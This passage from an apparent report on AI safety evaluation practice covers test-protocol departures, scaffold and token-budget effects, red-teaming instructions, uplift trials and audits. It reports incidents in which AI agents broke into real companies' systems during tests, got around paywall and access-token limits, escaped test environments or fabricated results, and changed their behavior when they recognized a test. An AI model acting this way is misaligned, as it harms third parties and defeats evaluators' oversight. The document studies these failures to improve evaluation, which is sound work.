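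In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic notified the agencies concerned and judged the impact to be minimal.

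Anthropic then suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports. This makes the tests safer but less realistic, since many people use Claude with live web access. Evaluators could use a closed copy of some websites, but a model might recognize the copy and behave differently. Results from before and after the suspension may also be hard to compare.

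Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August 2026, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Departures that go unnoticed

These investigations provide strong evidence that some tests departed from their design, and often explain why, but they cannot show how often tests go wrong unnoticed. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI discovered its agents' role only after Hugging Face reported an intrusion. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, Anthropic's incidents might have gone undetected for longer.

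METR (2026) wrote in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That may well be correct, but an initial scan can miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan missed one because it did not cover all the relevant transcripts.

The published figures also do not show how often the isolation failed. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. This is the share of reviewed runs in which Anthropic found that a model had broken into a real system. The isolation could have failed in more runs, because a model might have had an open connection and never used it, or used it harmlessly. If 6,000 runs had an unintended connection, to use an invented figure, the isolation would have failed in about 4% of all runs, a thousand times the share with known break-ins.

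The Decoder cites an earlier METR count of 44 incidents across the major developers, including cases in which agents broke out of test environments or fabricated results. Here too, the count alone cannot show how common such cases are. Reported incidents could also rise because companies are searching harder, as several did after July.

Many departures from protocol that matter for safety would never cause an incident. If testers use the wrong checkpoint, make half the planned attempts or leave out a tool, the test may give a falsely reassuring result. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, so it could not have found most of these mistakes. Laws that require companies to report incidents would not reveal them either if nobody noticed them.

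As with skipped tests, a random sample would give a better estimate of how often tests do not run as designed. Reviewers would need to draw runs from many separate tests, because one misconfigured environment can affect every run that uses it, and compare each run with its protocol.

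## Experiments on how much test conditions change results

The incident investigations found several departures from test design, such as an open network connection and a missing scoring check, but mostly could not show how much each one changed the scores. Researchers can measure this by changing one condition of a test and keeping the rest the same. Most such experiments so far use public benchmarks and models that anyone can query, because outsiders cannot rerun a company's confidential tests.

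### Scaffolds and question format

Developers often measure a model's safety by sending it questions directly, but many customers use it inside a scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether adding a scaffold changes the scores. The October version covers 60,112 scored answers from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The four benchmarks measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests.

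The models answered the questions in four configurations:

| Configuration | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers with no scaffold | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons, can use simple tools, and sees the results before it continues | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticizes the answer, and the first can revise it once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into smaller ones, separate copies answer them, and a last step combines the answers | 68.6% |

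Gringras decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 2 percentage points as negligible. The differences for ReAct and multi-agent were negligible by that standard. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

Much of the map-reduce loss seems to come from a change in the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. The copies then worked without the options, although the last step still had the full question. Gringras reran 200 questions on five of the models with the options restored for every copy:

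| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, this recovered 103 of the 173 lost safe answers, or about 60%. The missing options may not explain all of that recovery, because the new prompt also told the copies to consider the options. The 200 questions came only from the bias and truthfulness benchmarks, where map-reduce had done the most damage.

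In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 34% in multiple choice to 53% in open-ended form, while scores on a general knowledge test fell from 85% to 76%. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy better than Opus 4.6 in multiple choice (57% against 42%), but Opus 4.6 did better in open-ended form (75% against 60%). A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model scored the open-ended ones, so some of the difference may come from the scoring. Changing the format usually means changing the scoring too, so it makes sense to treat the two as one part of the protocol.

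Large effects on individual models can also cancel out in an average. Map-reduce barely changed the overall sycophancy score, but it made Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. To know whether changing the scaffold affects a model's score, an evaluator therefore has to test the change on that model.

The study has some weaknesses. The scaffolds were simple, and none of the benchmarks measures a dangerous ability such as hacking. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding Opus's results, the map-reduce loss was 5.6 points, so the main finding does not depend on that model.

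### Deviations in Gringras's own study

Gringras registered the study's plan before collecting data and lists nine deviations from it. The October version marks four as resolved because the study now follows the plan on those points.

One of the four shows how much a deviation can change results. The plan called for a language model to judge whether a model had refused a request, but an earlier version of the study used a keyword search. Gringras compared the two methods on five exploratory findings and found that the keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. On one measure, DeepSeek appeared to drop 14 points under the keyword search but rose about 4 points under the language model judge.

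The other five deviations remain:

- Gringras added a sixth model.
- The main analysis covers only the short version of the prompts.
- It uses a different statistical model from the planned one.
- It includes fewer checks of whether other reasonable analyses would give the same result.
- A configuration error limited every answer to 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed 2,048 with a scaffold.

The token limit may have affected Gemini 3 Pro's results by making some of its answers unreadable to the scoring program. On the multiple-choice questions, the program could not read 3.4% of Gemini's answers with ReAct, compared with 1.0% without a scaffold. ReAct made Gemini 1.6 points less safe if unreadable answers count as unsafe, but 0.6 points safer if they are left out.

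The numbered list of deviations omits what could have been a more serious problem. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced 2,000 sycophancy answers that were recorded as Gemini 3 Pro's. Gringras excluded these answers and discloses the error elsewhere in the paper. They made up about 3% of the data, but they were all of Gemini's results on that benchmark.

### Scaffolds and measured ability

Scaffolds can have larger effects on tests of what a model can do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models using GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. On the harder of two task levels, accuracy differed between the best and worst scaffolds by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5.

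Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the more elaborate scaffolds on the harder tasks. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a better model will make up for a poor scaffold.

The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, which occurred mostly with the two more elaborate scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap for Opus to 14 points, but this would be a Type III error because it attributes the unfinished runs to the scaffolds rather than to the fault.

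The scaffold's true effect could also be smaller than 28 points. The simplest scaffold had a different web tool from the other two, contrary to Starace's plan, so the tool may explain part of the gap. Even three equally good scaffolds would show some gap between the highest and lowest scores by chance.

Other evidence suggests that switching between two well-made scaffolds may make little difference. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat it in 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

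METR's result is weaker evidence than Gringras's finding that two scaffolds made a negligible difference. Gringras set a margin and showed that the average effect fell within it, while METR did not detect a difference but could have missed a moderate one. An evaluator who wants to claim that changing the scaffold is harmless should set a margin first, as Gringras did.

### Elicitation and token budgets

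In the best-known example of an elicitation gap, from 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Stein-Perlman pointed out in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that METR had already obtained 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. The newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test, so the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so the gap may partly reflect different test conditions rather than weaker elicitation.

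Stein-Perlman gives two other examples from that period. Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Other researchers used better elicitation to raise the score on one set of Meta's cybersecurity tests from 5% to 100%.

Allowing more attempts can greatly raise the measured success rate without any change in the model. If a model succeeds at a task 15% of the time, the chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts is 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%. The right number of attempts depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying.

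By 2026, researchers could measure the effect of one part of elicitation, the token budget, much more precisely. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. If a company set its danger threshold at eight hours, the same model would be below it with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one.

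A small token budget affects results most on long tasks. AISI found that models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a fixed limit stops the longest tasks first. An expert would need about 20 hours to break into one simulated network, and no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. More tokens helped much less where a model could not check its own work. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

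Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. When AISI used the larger budget, its estimate of the rate of progress over the past year was about 60% higher. An institute could therefore follow the same test protocol exactly every year and still underestimate each new generation of models by more than the last.

UK AISI used a 2.5-million-token limit and a simple scaffold to make results comparable across models, and accepted that they understated what models could do. A lower limit also costs less. In earlier work with the security company Irregular, UK AISI found that some hard challenges cost nearly $100 per run, so 300 attempts at one of them would cost almost $30,000. A sensible compromise is to keep the old limit for comparisons and use a larger budget for the safety claim. AISI now tests models at several budgets and checks whether their scores are still rising.

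*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of academic AI evaluations, argues that if a claim about a model's ability doesn't say how the testers elicited that ability, it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

### Access, data and computing power

An evaluator who cannot get deeper access to a model might be able to compensate with more queries or more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks:

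- estimating a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people
- detecting whether a developer had secretly returned the model's answer to a different question
- detecting whether a language model was lying

For each task, the researchers varied access, data and computing power, and measured how well the probes did with each combination. Access ranged from the model's outputs alone to its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculations. Data was the number of queries or transcripts the auditor had, and computing power was the size of the probe.

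The results can be drawn as level curves, like contour lines on a map, with each curve joining combinations of resources that give equally good audits. If one curve passes through "high access, little data" and "low access, lots of data", an auditor can make up for limited access with more data. If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit.

The lie detection scores below show how this works. Each score is the chance that the probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, averaged across four language models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

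| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Whether more data can replace access to a model's hidden layers depends partly on the score an audit needs. An auditor can reach 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, or with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Reaching 0.95 requires a hidden layer, at least within the amounts of data the researchers tested. The model also matters, since more data could make up for the missing layers with Mistral's model but not with the other three.

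The result was different for fairness estimation, where more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the smallest probes, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. The main difficulty is estimating those averages from a limited sample.

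Suppose a model approves about half of the applicants in each of two groups, and an auditor divides *n* queries equally between the groups. The standard error of the estimated gap is √(0.25/(*n*/2) + 0.25/(*n*/2)), which equals 1/√*n*. It is 10 percentage points with 100 queries and 5 with 400, and inspecting the model's internals does not add applicants to the sample.

A model's outputs may not be enough to detect lies, because a lie and an honest mistake can use the same words, but its hidden layers may contain signs of the difference. Nearly all of the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, so a company could give an auditor most of what this task requires without giving access to the whole model.

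In the task of detecting substituted answers, the probe scored about 0.5 when the auditor could see only the model's yes-or-no predictions, no matter how many queries it had. With only that access, an auditor could have completed every planned query without learning whether answers had been substituted.

Even with full access and the most data, probes that scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on scored only 0.67 on new types. More data sometimes lowered their scores on new types, possibly because they had learned details specific to the training examples. A protocol for lie detection should therefore test the detector on kinds of lies that the auditors did not use to build it.

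The exact trade-offs probably will not carry over to real audits. The fairness and substitution tasks used tiny models with five inputs, and the largest language model had 72 billion parameters. The level curves also use the best of 64 runs for each combination, which an auditor could not identify without knowing the right answers. The explanation for why fairness and lie detection differ is more likely to hold, because it depends on where the relevant information is rather than on model size.

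### Instructions to red-teamers

Red-teaming protocols often leave the choice of attack open, but the instructions still influence what testers find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others listed specific categories of harm.

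The researchers then ran an experiment with five real sets of instructions from organizations including Anthropic, Meta and AISI. They rewrote each one for three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version to write 100 attacks, and the researchers tried every attack on five models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
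|---|---|
| Harm described broadly / in moderate detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm / with one | 18.7% / 15.1% |

More detailed instructions sometimes made attacks less successful. On GLM-5.2, one of the target models, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm only in general terms, but 5.3% when they named a specific harm such as making ricin. The researchers suggest that naming a severe harm triggers the model's refusals. For psychological harm, attacks succeeded most often with the most specific instructions.

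The findings on examples and definitions are less certain than those on the level of detail. The researchers deliberately varied the level of detail, but they did not add or remove examples or definitions. Instead, they compared original sets that had these features with sets that did not. There were only five original sets, and they also differed in other ways.

Feffer and colleagues also estimated that results varied almost as much with the kind of harm in the instructions as with the target model. A typical change of model multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.31, and a typical change of harm multiplied them by about 1.24. From a starting success rate of 17%, these changes would raise the rate to about 21% and 20%, respectively.

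If red-teamers find nothing, they have evidence only about the harms they were looking for. Reports should therefore include the instructions the red-teamers were given or, if publishing them would help attackers, at least describe which harms the instructions covered and in how much detail.

The experiment used language models as attackers, although the original instructions were for people. Human red-teamers might ignore poor instructions or ask for clarification. A single language model also judged whether attacks had succeeded. However, the main patterns held when the researchers used a more capable commercial model as the attacker and as the target.

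### Evaluation awareness

Testers can control a model's tools, budget and instructions, but have less control over whether it recognizes the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) notes that recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all speculated in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. Such remarks alone do not show that the models changed their behavior.

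Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed the model's thoughts about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. The experiment covered only one older model, and editing a model's reasoning could affect its behavior in other ways. But when Anthropic suppressed internal signals of evaluation awareness in two newer models, certain kinds of misbehavior also increased somewhat.

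Reading a model's reasoning will not catch every case of awareness of being tested. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. The methods for detecting unspoken awareness are indirect, so the 6.5% figure is uncertain.

Even a test that follows its protocol exactly can make a model look safer than it is if the model recognizes that it is being tested. To reduce this risk, a protocol can require testers to measure how often the model recognizes the test and to repeat the test with that recognition suppressed. Apollo Research points out that outside evaluators would need the same tools for this as the company's own staff.

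### Which components are essential

Which components are essential depends on the claim, and the experiments suggest some examples:

| Component | Essential to the claim that... | Less important when... |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, scaffold and token budget | a model cannot complete a long task | the model succeeds anyway, or more tokens no longer raise its score |
| Question format and scoring method | one model is safer than another, or a score is below a threshold | both formats lead to the same conclusion |
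| Number of queries | an average, such as a fairness gap, is small | the auditor needs only one clear example of a problem |
| Access to the model's internal workings | its answers are genuine or honest | the outputs contain all the relevant information |
| Instructions to red-teamers | testers looked for a certain harm and did not find it | they found it |
| Checks for evaluation awareness | a model that behaves well in tests will do so in ordinary use | the model misbehaves even though it recognizes the test |

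The exact model version is essential to all of these claims.

Many of these departures make a model look safer than it is. A small budget, a missing tool or narrow instructions can hide a danger, but they rarely make a safe model look dangerous. If testers find that a model can break into a network even under these limits, the finding is usually sound. Changes to format or scoring can move a result in either direction, so evaluators cannot treat the result as a lower bound on how dangerous the model is.

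The effects may be much larger or smaller in a company's own tests. Several experiments used small or older models, and most used public benchmarks, which models may have seen in training. Most also changed only one or two conditions at a time. In a real test, a short budget and a poor scaffold together might lower scores more than the separate experiments suggest.

Evaluators can get more relevant figures by experimenting on their own protocols. They could first run a few tasks with the full setup, then repeat them with half the budget, a different scaffold or another question format. If changing a component makes a large difference to the results, they should list it as essential before starting the main test.

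## Interviews and field trials: how testers work

Experiments can measure how much a smaller budget or a different scaffold changes a score, but they can't show why testers cut the budget or chose that scaffold. The reasons seldom appear in test logs or published reports. In three recent studies, researchers asked the people who do the testing.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI systems or work closely with people who do. Ten worked at technology companies and most of the rest at universities. The researchers found them through networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then through the participants' contacts. They asked what the daily work involves, how testers develop their strategies and tools, and how their organizations affect the work.

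In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The researchers invited 76 people, starting with those whose datasets and papers had the most downloads and citations. Fifteen of the 22 who accepted were PhD students. The interviews covered how participants build and evaluate these datasets, why they do it that way, and what support they need.

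Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, contacted 53 people and interviewed 16 who had run or were running uplift studies. They asked them about problems with the method and possible solutions. The interviews covered 16 studies, three of which the interviewees did not expect to publish.

### Different ideas of red-teaming

A 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues found that people used "red-teaming" for activities with very different purposes, targets and settings, and the interviews suggest that they still do. In China, testers at outsourcing firms told Ren and colleagues that they simulate hackers, while a tester at a technology company described evaluating how systems and their users react. Of the 22 dataset practitioners, 20 saw red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, and two saw it as a way to detect certain kinds of bad content.

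Red-teamers who search for successful attacks count how many they find and how varied they are, while those who detect bad content compare a model's answers with labels assigned beforehand. Readers who are told only that red-teaming found few problems cannot tell which kind of work the testers did.

### Pressure to find less

Some testers in China had managers who did not want them to succeed. On the fifth day of one test, a tester's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win because it "would avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". Another tester's team found a way to pause the sensors that fed an AI weather system, and generated false disaster reports. The leaders first thought the reports might be useful for promotion on social media, then angrily ordered the team to stop its attacks. If a report on this test gave the number of successful attacks but left out the order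 to stop, readers would think the test had been completed.

Ren and colleagues attribute much of this resistance to timing. Eleven participants described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four said it started just before release. By then, fixing a serious flaw can be expensive and delay the launch. Testers may also lack the standing to object. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

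Other testers followed their instructions, but the instructions were narrow. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a list of keywords and checked whether the company's AI wrote comments containing them. Their discussions covered only the assigned words. These testers could follow their instructions perfectly and still miss any harm that did not involve a listed word. A company might settle for this because regulators tend to go after the worst offender, an engineer at an online shopping company told Ren and colleagues. The engineer's own company therefore aimed only to do slightly better than the worst offender.

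A manager on another project told testers to avoid attacks already documented online, reasoning that the engineers would have fixed those weaknesses. Testers should check that assumption, especially since attackers can read the same documents.

Most of these tests concerned ordinary products, such as shopping and education tools, so they may not resemble tests for bioweapons or hacking abilities at the largest AI companies. But Holden Karnofsky described similar pressure to avoid bad news just before a launch under Anthropic's old safety policy, so the incentive is not limited to China or to small products.

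### Shortages of data, time and access

The dataset practitioners had more freedom, and many of their departures from published methods were their own decisions. One removed 100 copyright-related prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, because he disagreed with how its creators had labeled them. This may have improved the test, but readers would need to know about the removal to interpret his scores, which were no longer directly comparable with those from the full set.

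Testers also compromised because of scale. One participant helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Practitioners with that many chats rely on language models to judge the answers, but another participant found that such judges gave different scores to the same prompt. A third thought that only a professional could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate, yet none of the 22 participants had worked on red-teaming with anyone from outside computer science.

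Companies can also interrupt a test. OpenAI banned one laboratory from its API after flagging its red-teaming as a breach of the terms of use. The study required the researchers to generate harmful content. Even a careful team cannot complete its planned runs if it loses access halfway through.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also found that participants often didn't test models the way they recommended. Participants stressed that models should be tested with whole conversations, since a model that refuses a direct question about bombs may answer it after several innocent-looking messages. But 19 of the 22 tested only single prompts.

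### When the model changes during a study

A company can change its model in the middle of an uplift trial, a problem that drug researchers rarely face. Paskov and colleagues call this a threat to "intervention fidelity", meaning that participants may not receive the treatment specified in the study design. One expert noticed that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The expert said that this leaves researchers comparing unlike things over a three-month study.

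How a model update during a trial damages the results depends on who gets it. If everyone in the AI group gets it at the same time, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result describes a changing system instead of one model. If only some participants get it, some of the differences between them may come from the versions they used.

Control groups can also depart from the plan, because almost anyone can open a chatbot, whereas people who receive a placebo in a drug trial usually cannot obtain the real drug. The experts suggested providing restricted laptops, keeping the groups apart, and offering an amnesty after the study in which participants could admit to using AI without penalty. Researchers could then exclude the data of those who did.

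Budgets affect who takes part in a study. One expert wanted to study AI in legal work but recruited law students because practicing lawyers cost too much. This is a reasonable compromise if the report mentions it, but reports often omit even basic details. Another expert said it was often impossible to tell from a model card whether participants in an uplift study had a day or a week for the task.

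### How far to trust these accounts

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose interviews partly because watching people work doesn't always show why they do what they do. The reason for a deviation can change how it should be interpreted. Suppose two teams each make 150 of 300 planned attempts to break into a network, one because its money ran out and the other because a manager stopped the test when attacks began to succeed. Both would get the same adherence score for attempts. The first team's result is less precise, which a larger budget would fix. The second team's result probably understates the danger, and more money would not help unless the team could also refuse to stop.

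None of the three studies can show how common any practice is, because their samples are small and nonrandom. People who agree to an interview may be unusually proud of their work or unusually unhappy with their employer.

Confidentiality keeps many of the people whose tests matter most out of interview studies. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 industry practitioners, but only three took part, and only one of the 16 uplift experts worked for an AI company. The uplift experts approved their quotations before publication, which probably encouraged them to speak freely but also let them remove anything embarrassing.

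Participants may also want to look competent. A tester could describe a shortcut as a considered choice, or blame a manager for a weak result. Ren and colleagues give the testers' side of the disputes with managers, who might have described them differently. To reduce this problem, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues read each participant's papers and datasets beforehand and asked about specific decisions. Researchers with access to test logs could also check the stated reasons against them.

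### The Active Site trial

Uplift studies are the AI safety tests most like clinical trials, and the best-documented example here follows clinical practice closely. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial by the research group Active Site. The trial tested whether AI helps novices do the kinds of laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, the tasks used harmless materials and did not add up to a complete procedure.

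The trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

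The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

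The trial is weak evidence that AI gave no help, but better evidence against a very large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

Some participants barely used the AI, while one generated 1.4 million tokens. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. In program evaluation terms, the researchers delivered the planned access, but participant responsiveness varied. The trial therefore measured what these novices achieved with the models, which may be much less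 than a skilled user could achieve.

### Changes to the trial's plan

Hong and colleagues registered their plan before participants started and disclosed several later changes:

| Change | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Easier pipetting standard for moving on to later tasks | Day 2 | Few participants met the original standard |
| Less DNA required in the assembly task | Before the first sample | The supplied kit could not produce the original amount |
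| AI group gained GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | 7 and 18 August | The companies released new models |
| Amount of virus required for success cut by 80% | After the trial, before unblinding | Participants had received only small volumes of DNA |
| Different statistical test | Before unblinding | Too few successes for the planned test |

The change to the virus requirement altered the definition of success after the trial had ended. It looks the most worrying of the changes for that reason, but the investigators and analysts did not yet know which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen a threshold to favor either group. Publishing the results under both thresholds is a good way to show how much such a change matters.

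The whole AI group got access to the new models at the same time, so the comparison stayed fair. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks.

The researchers also checked whether participants had followed the plan. In each group, 64 people attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The main analysis included everyone, which preserves the benefit of random assignment, and a second analysis included only these regular attenders. The main result was much the same in both, but the AI group's lead at growing cells was statistically significant only in the second analysis (79.7% against 62.5%). AI evaluators could also report one result for all planned runs and another for the runs that went as intended.

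Four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally for help with the study, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four did not change any conclusions.

### A smaller pilot at Los Alamos

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tried a similar idea with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Both groups had to insert DNA into bacteria to make them produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. The work took about three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

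| | Active Site | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 10 |
| Time | 39 sessions over eight weeks | About three days per attempt, up to two attempts |
| Expert help | None | Brief help for anyone who got stuck |
| Completed with AI | 4 of 77 | 4 of 5 |
| Completed without AI | 5 of 76 | 3 of 5 |

On the first attempt, three people in the AI group finished, compared with one in the internet group. After the second attempt, the groups differed by one person, far too few to show whether AI helped. A final chemical test found proinsulin in three of the AI group's four completed samples and two of the internet group's three.

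The help from experts makes the comparison harder to interpret, because it probably allowed some people to finish who would otherwise have failed. The researchers wanted everyone to get as far as possible so that they could see where people struggled, which makes sense in a pilot. The results table also suggests that two people in the internet group began their second attempt on day two, although the plan allowed everyone to repeat the whole process.

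The researchers had also changed the AI tool. They first tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, but volunteers found it distracting, and it often told them to press red buttons that did not exist. Switching to the text-based o1 seemed to solve this problem. Changing the tool during a pilot is sensible because finding such faults is one of a pilot's main purposes.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should focus on describing how people use AI instead of testing for statistical significance. The study's observations were more useful than its success rates. But a company that wants to claim its model adds little risk still needs an estimate of the effect, and a study of ten people is too small to provide one.

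### Why trials miss release dates

A researcher who helped run the Active Site trial concluded in an essay for METR that trials like it do not fit commercial release schedules. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while participants in the trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory. Four new frontier models came out during that time. The results appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session.

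Another lesson is that skilled staff were harder to find than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million estimated for one leading biology benchmark, but four people had to work on it for more than a year. Trials with expert teams will be even harder, according to the essay, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

METR's essay proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that companies run on each model. The Los Alamos researchers similarly suggest using large trials to design benchmarks. This approach would work only if a company could strengthen its safeguards when a trial found a problem after release, which it could not do if the model's weights had been available for anyone to download.

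The other two lessons are about how companies use the results. A trial may underestimate the risk because users get better at working with a model over time, so it should not be the only evidence. And because safeguards can take months to build, companies should have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

A company that promised a new laboratory trial before every release would probably have to delay its models, shorten the trials or break the promise. It would do better to promise regular trials and, for each new model, state which trial it relies on and how much more capable the model is than those tested. The Active Site result, for instance, is poor evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

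## Legally required audits and what inspectors found

Testers' own accounts are hard to check against what they did, but officials have reviewed the work behind a few kinds of legally required audits. The main AI example is New York City's law on hiring software. Financial auditing has a much longer record of such inspections.

### New York's bias audits

New York's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or to choose staff for promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify applicants that a tool will assess them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

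The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. A group's ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 has complied with this law if it publishes the figure, though it may be breaking other laws.

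According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also leave auditors largely free to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can leave out data from certain periods if they disclose that they did. Two auditors who follow the rules could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the law, including auditors. The auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and from the vendors that make the tools. The interviewees also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor, which the law does not clearly define. Without the vendor's data, an auditor may be able to calculate the required ratios from the employer's records but not find out why a ratio is low.

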